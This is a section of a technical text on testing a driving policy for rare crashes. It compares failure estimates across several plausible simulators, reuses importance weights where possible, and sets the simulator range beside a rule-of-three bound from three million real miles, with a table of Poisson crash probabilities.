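### A range over plausible simulators

The tester can also repeat the estimate with several simulators that all fit the recordings acceptably but differ, for example, in their training data, their formulas for extreme values or their assumptions about what causes crashes. Reporting the lowest and highest results shows how much the estimate depends on choices that the data did not settle. Bousquet notes that an uncertain input distribution likewise leads to a range of failure probabilities, and that calculating the ends of that range is as hard as estimating a single rare probability.

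The range can be wide even when the simulators are similar. With 200 recorded values from a Gaussian distribution, the estimated spread has a standard error of about 5%. In the Gaussian example, a spread 5% too large gives a failure probability about ten times as high as a spread 5% too small. If the simulators differ only in the probabilities they assign to disturbances, the tester can reuse one set of failures and recalculate their importance weights for each simulator. If they also predict different outcomes, the tester has to run the policy again in each one.

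This range is not a confidence interval. All the simulators may have the same gap, for example if they learned from recordings in which nobody ran a red light. The tester should therefore report the range beside the bound from real driving, which does not depend on any simulator. Suppose a policy has driven three million comparable miles without a certain type of crash. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one such crash per million miles. Four simulators predict different rates:

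| Predicted crashes per million miles | Expected crashes in three million miles | Chance of no crash | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.09 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 41% | 59% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

The clean record is strong evidence against the simulator that predicts three crashes per million miles, but it hardly distinguishes between the other three, whose predictions differ by a factor of up to 300. A single real crash would be strong evidence against the simulator that predicts the lowest crash rate, no matter how many rollouts the tester had used to calculate that rate.
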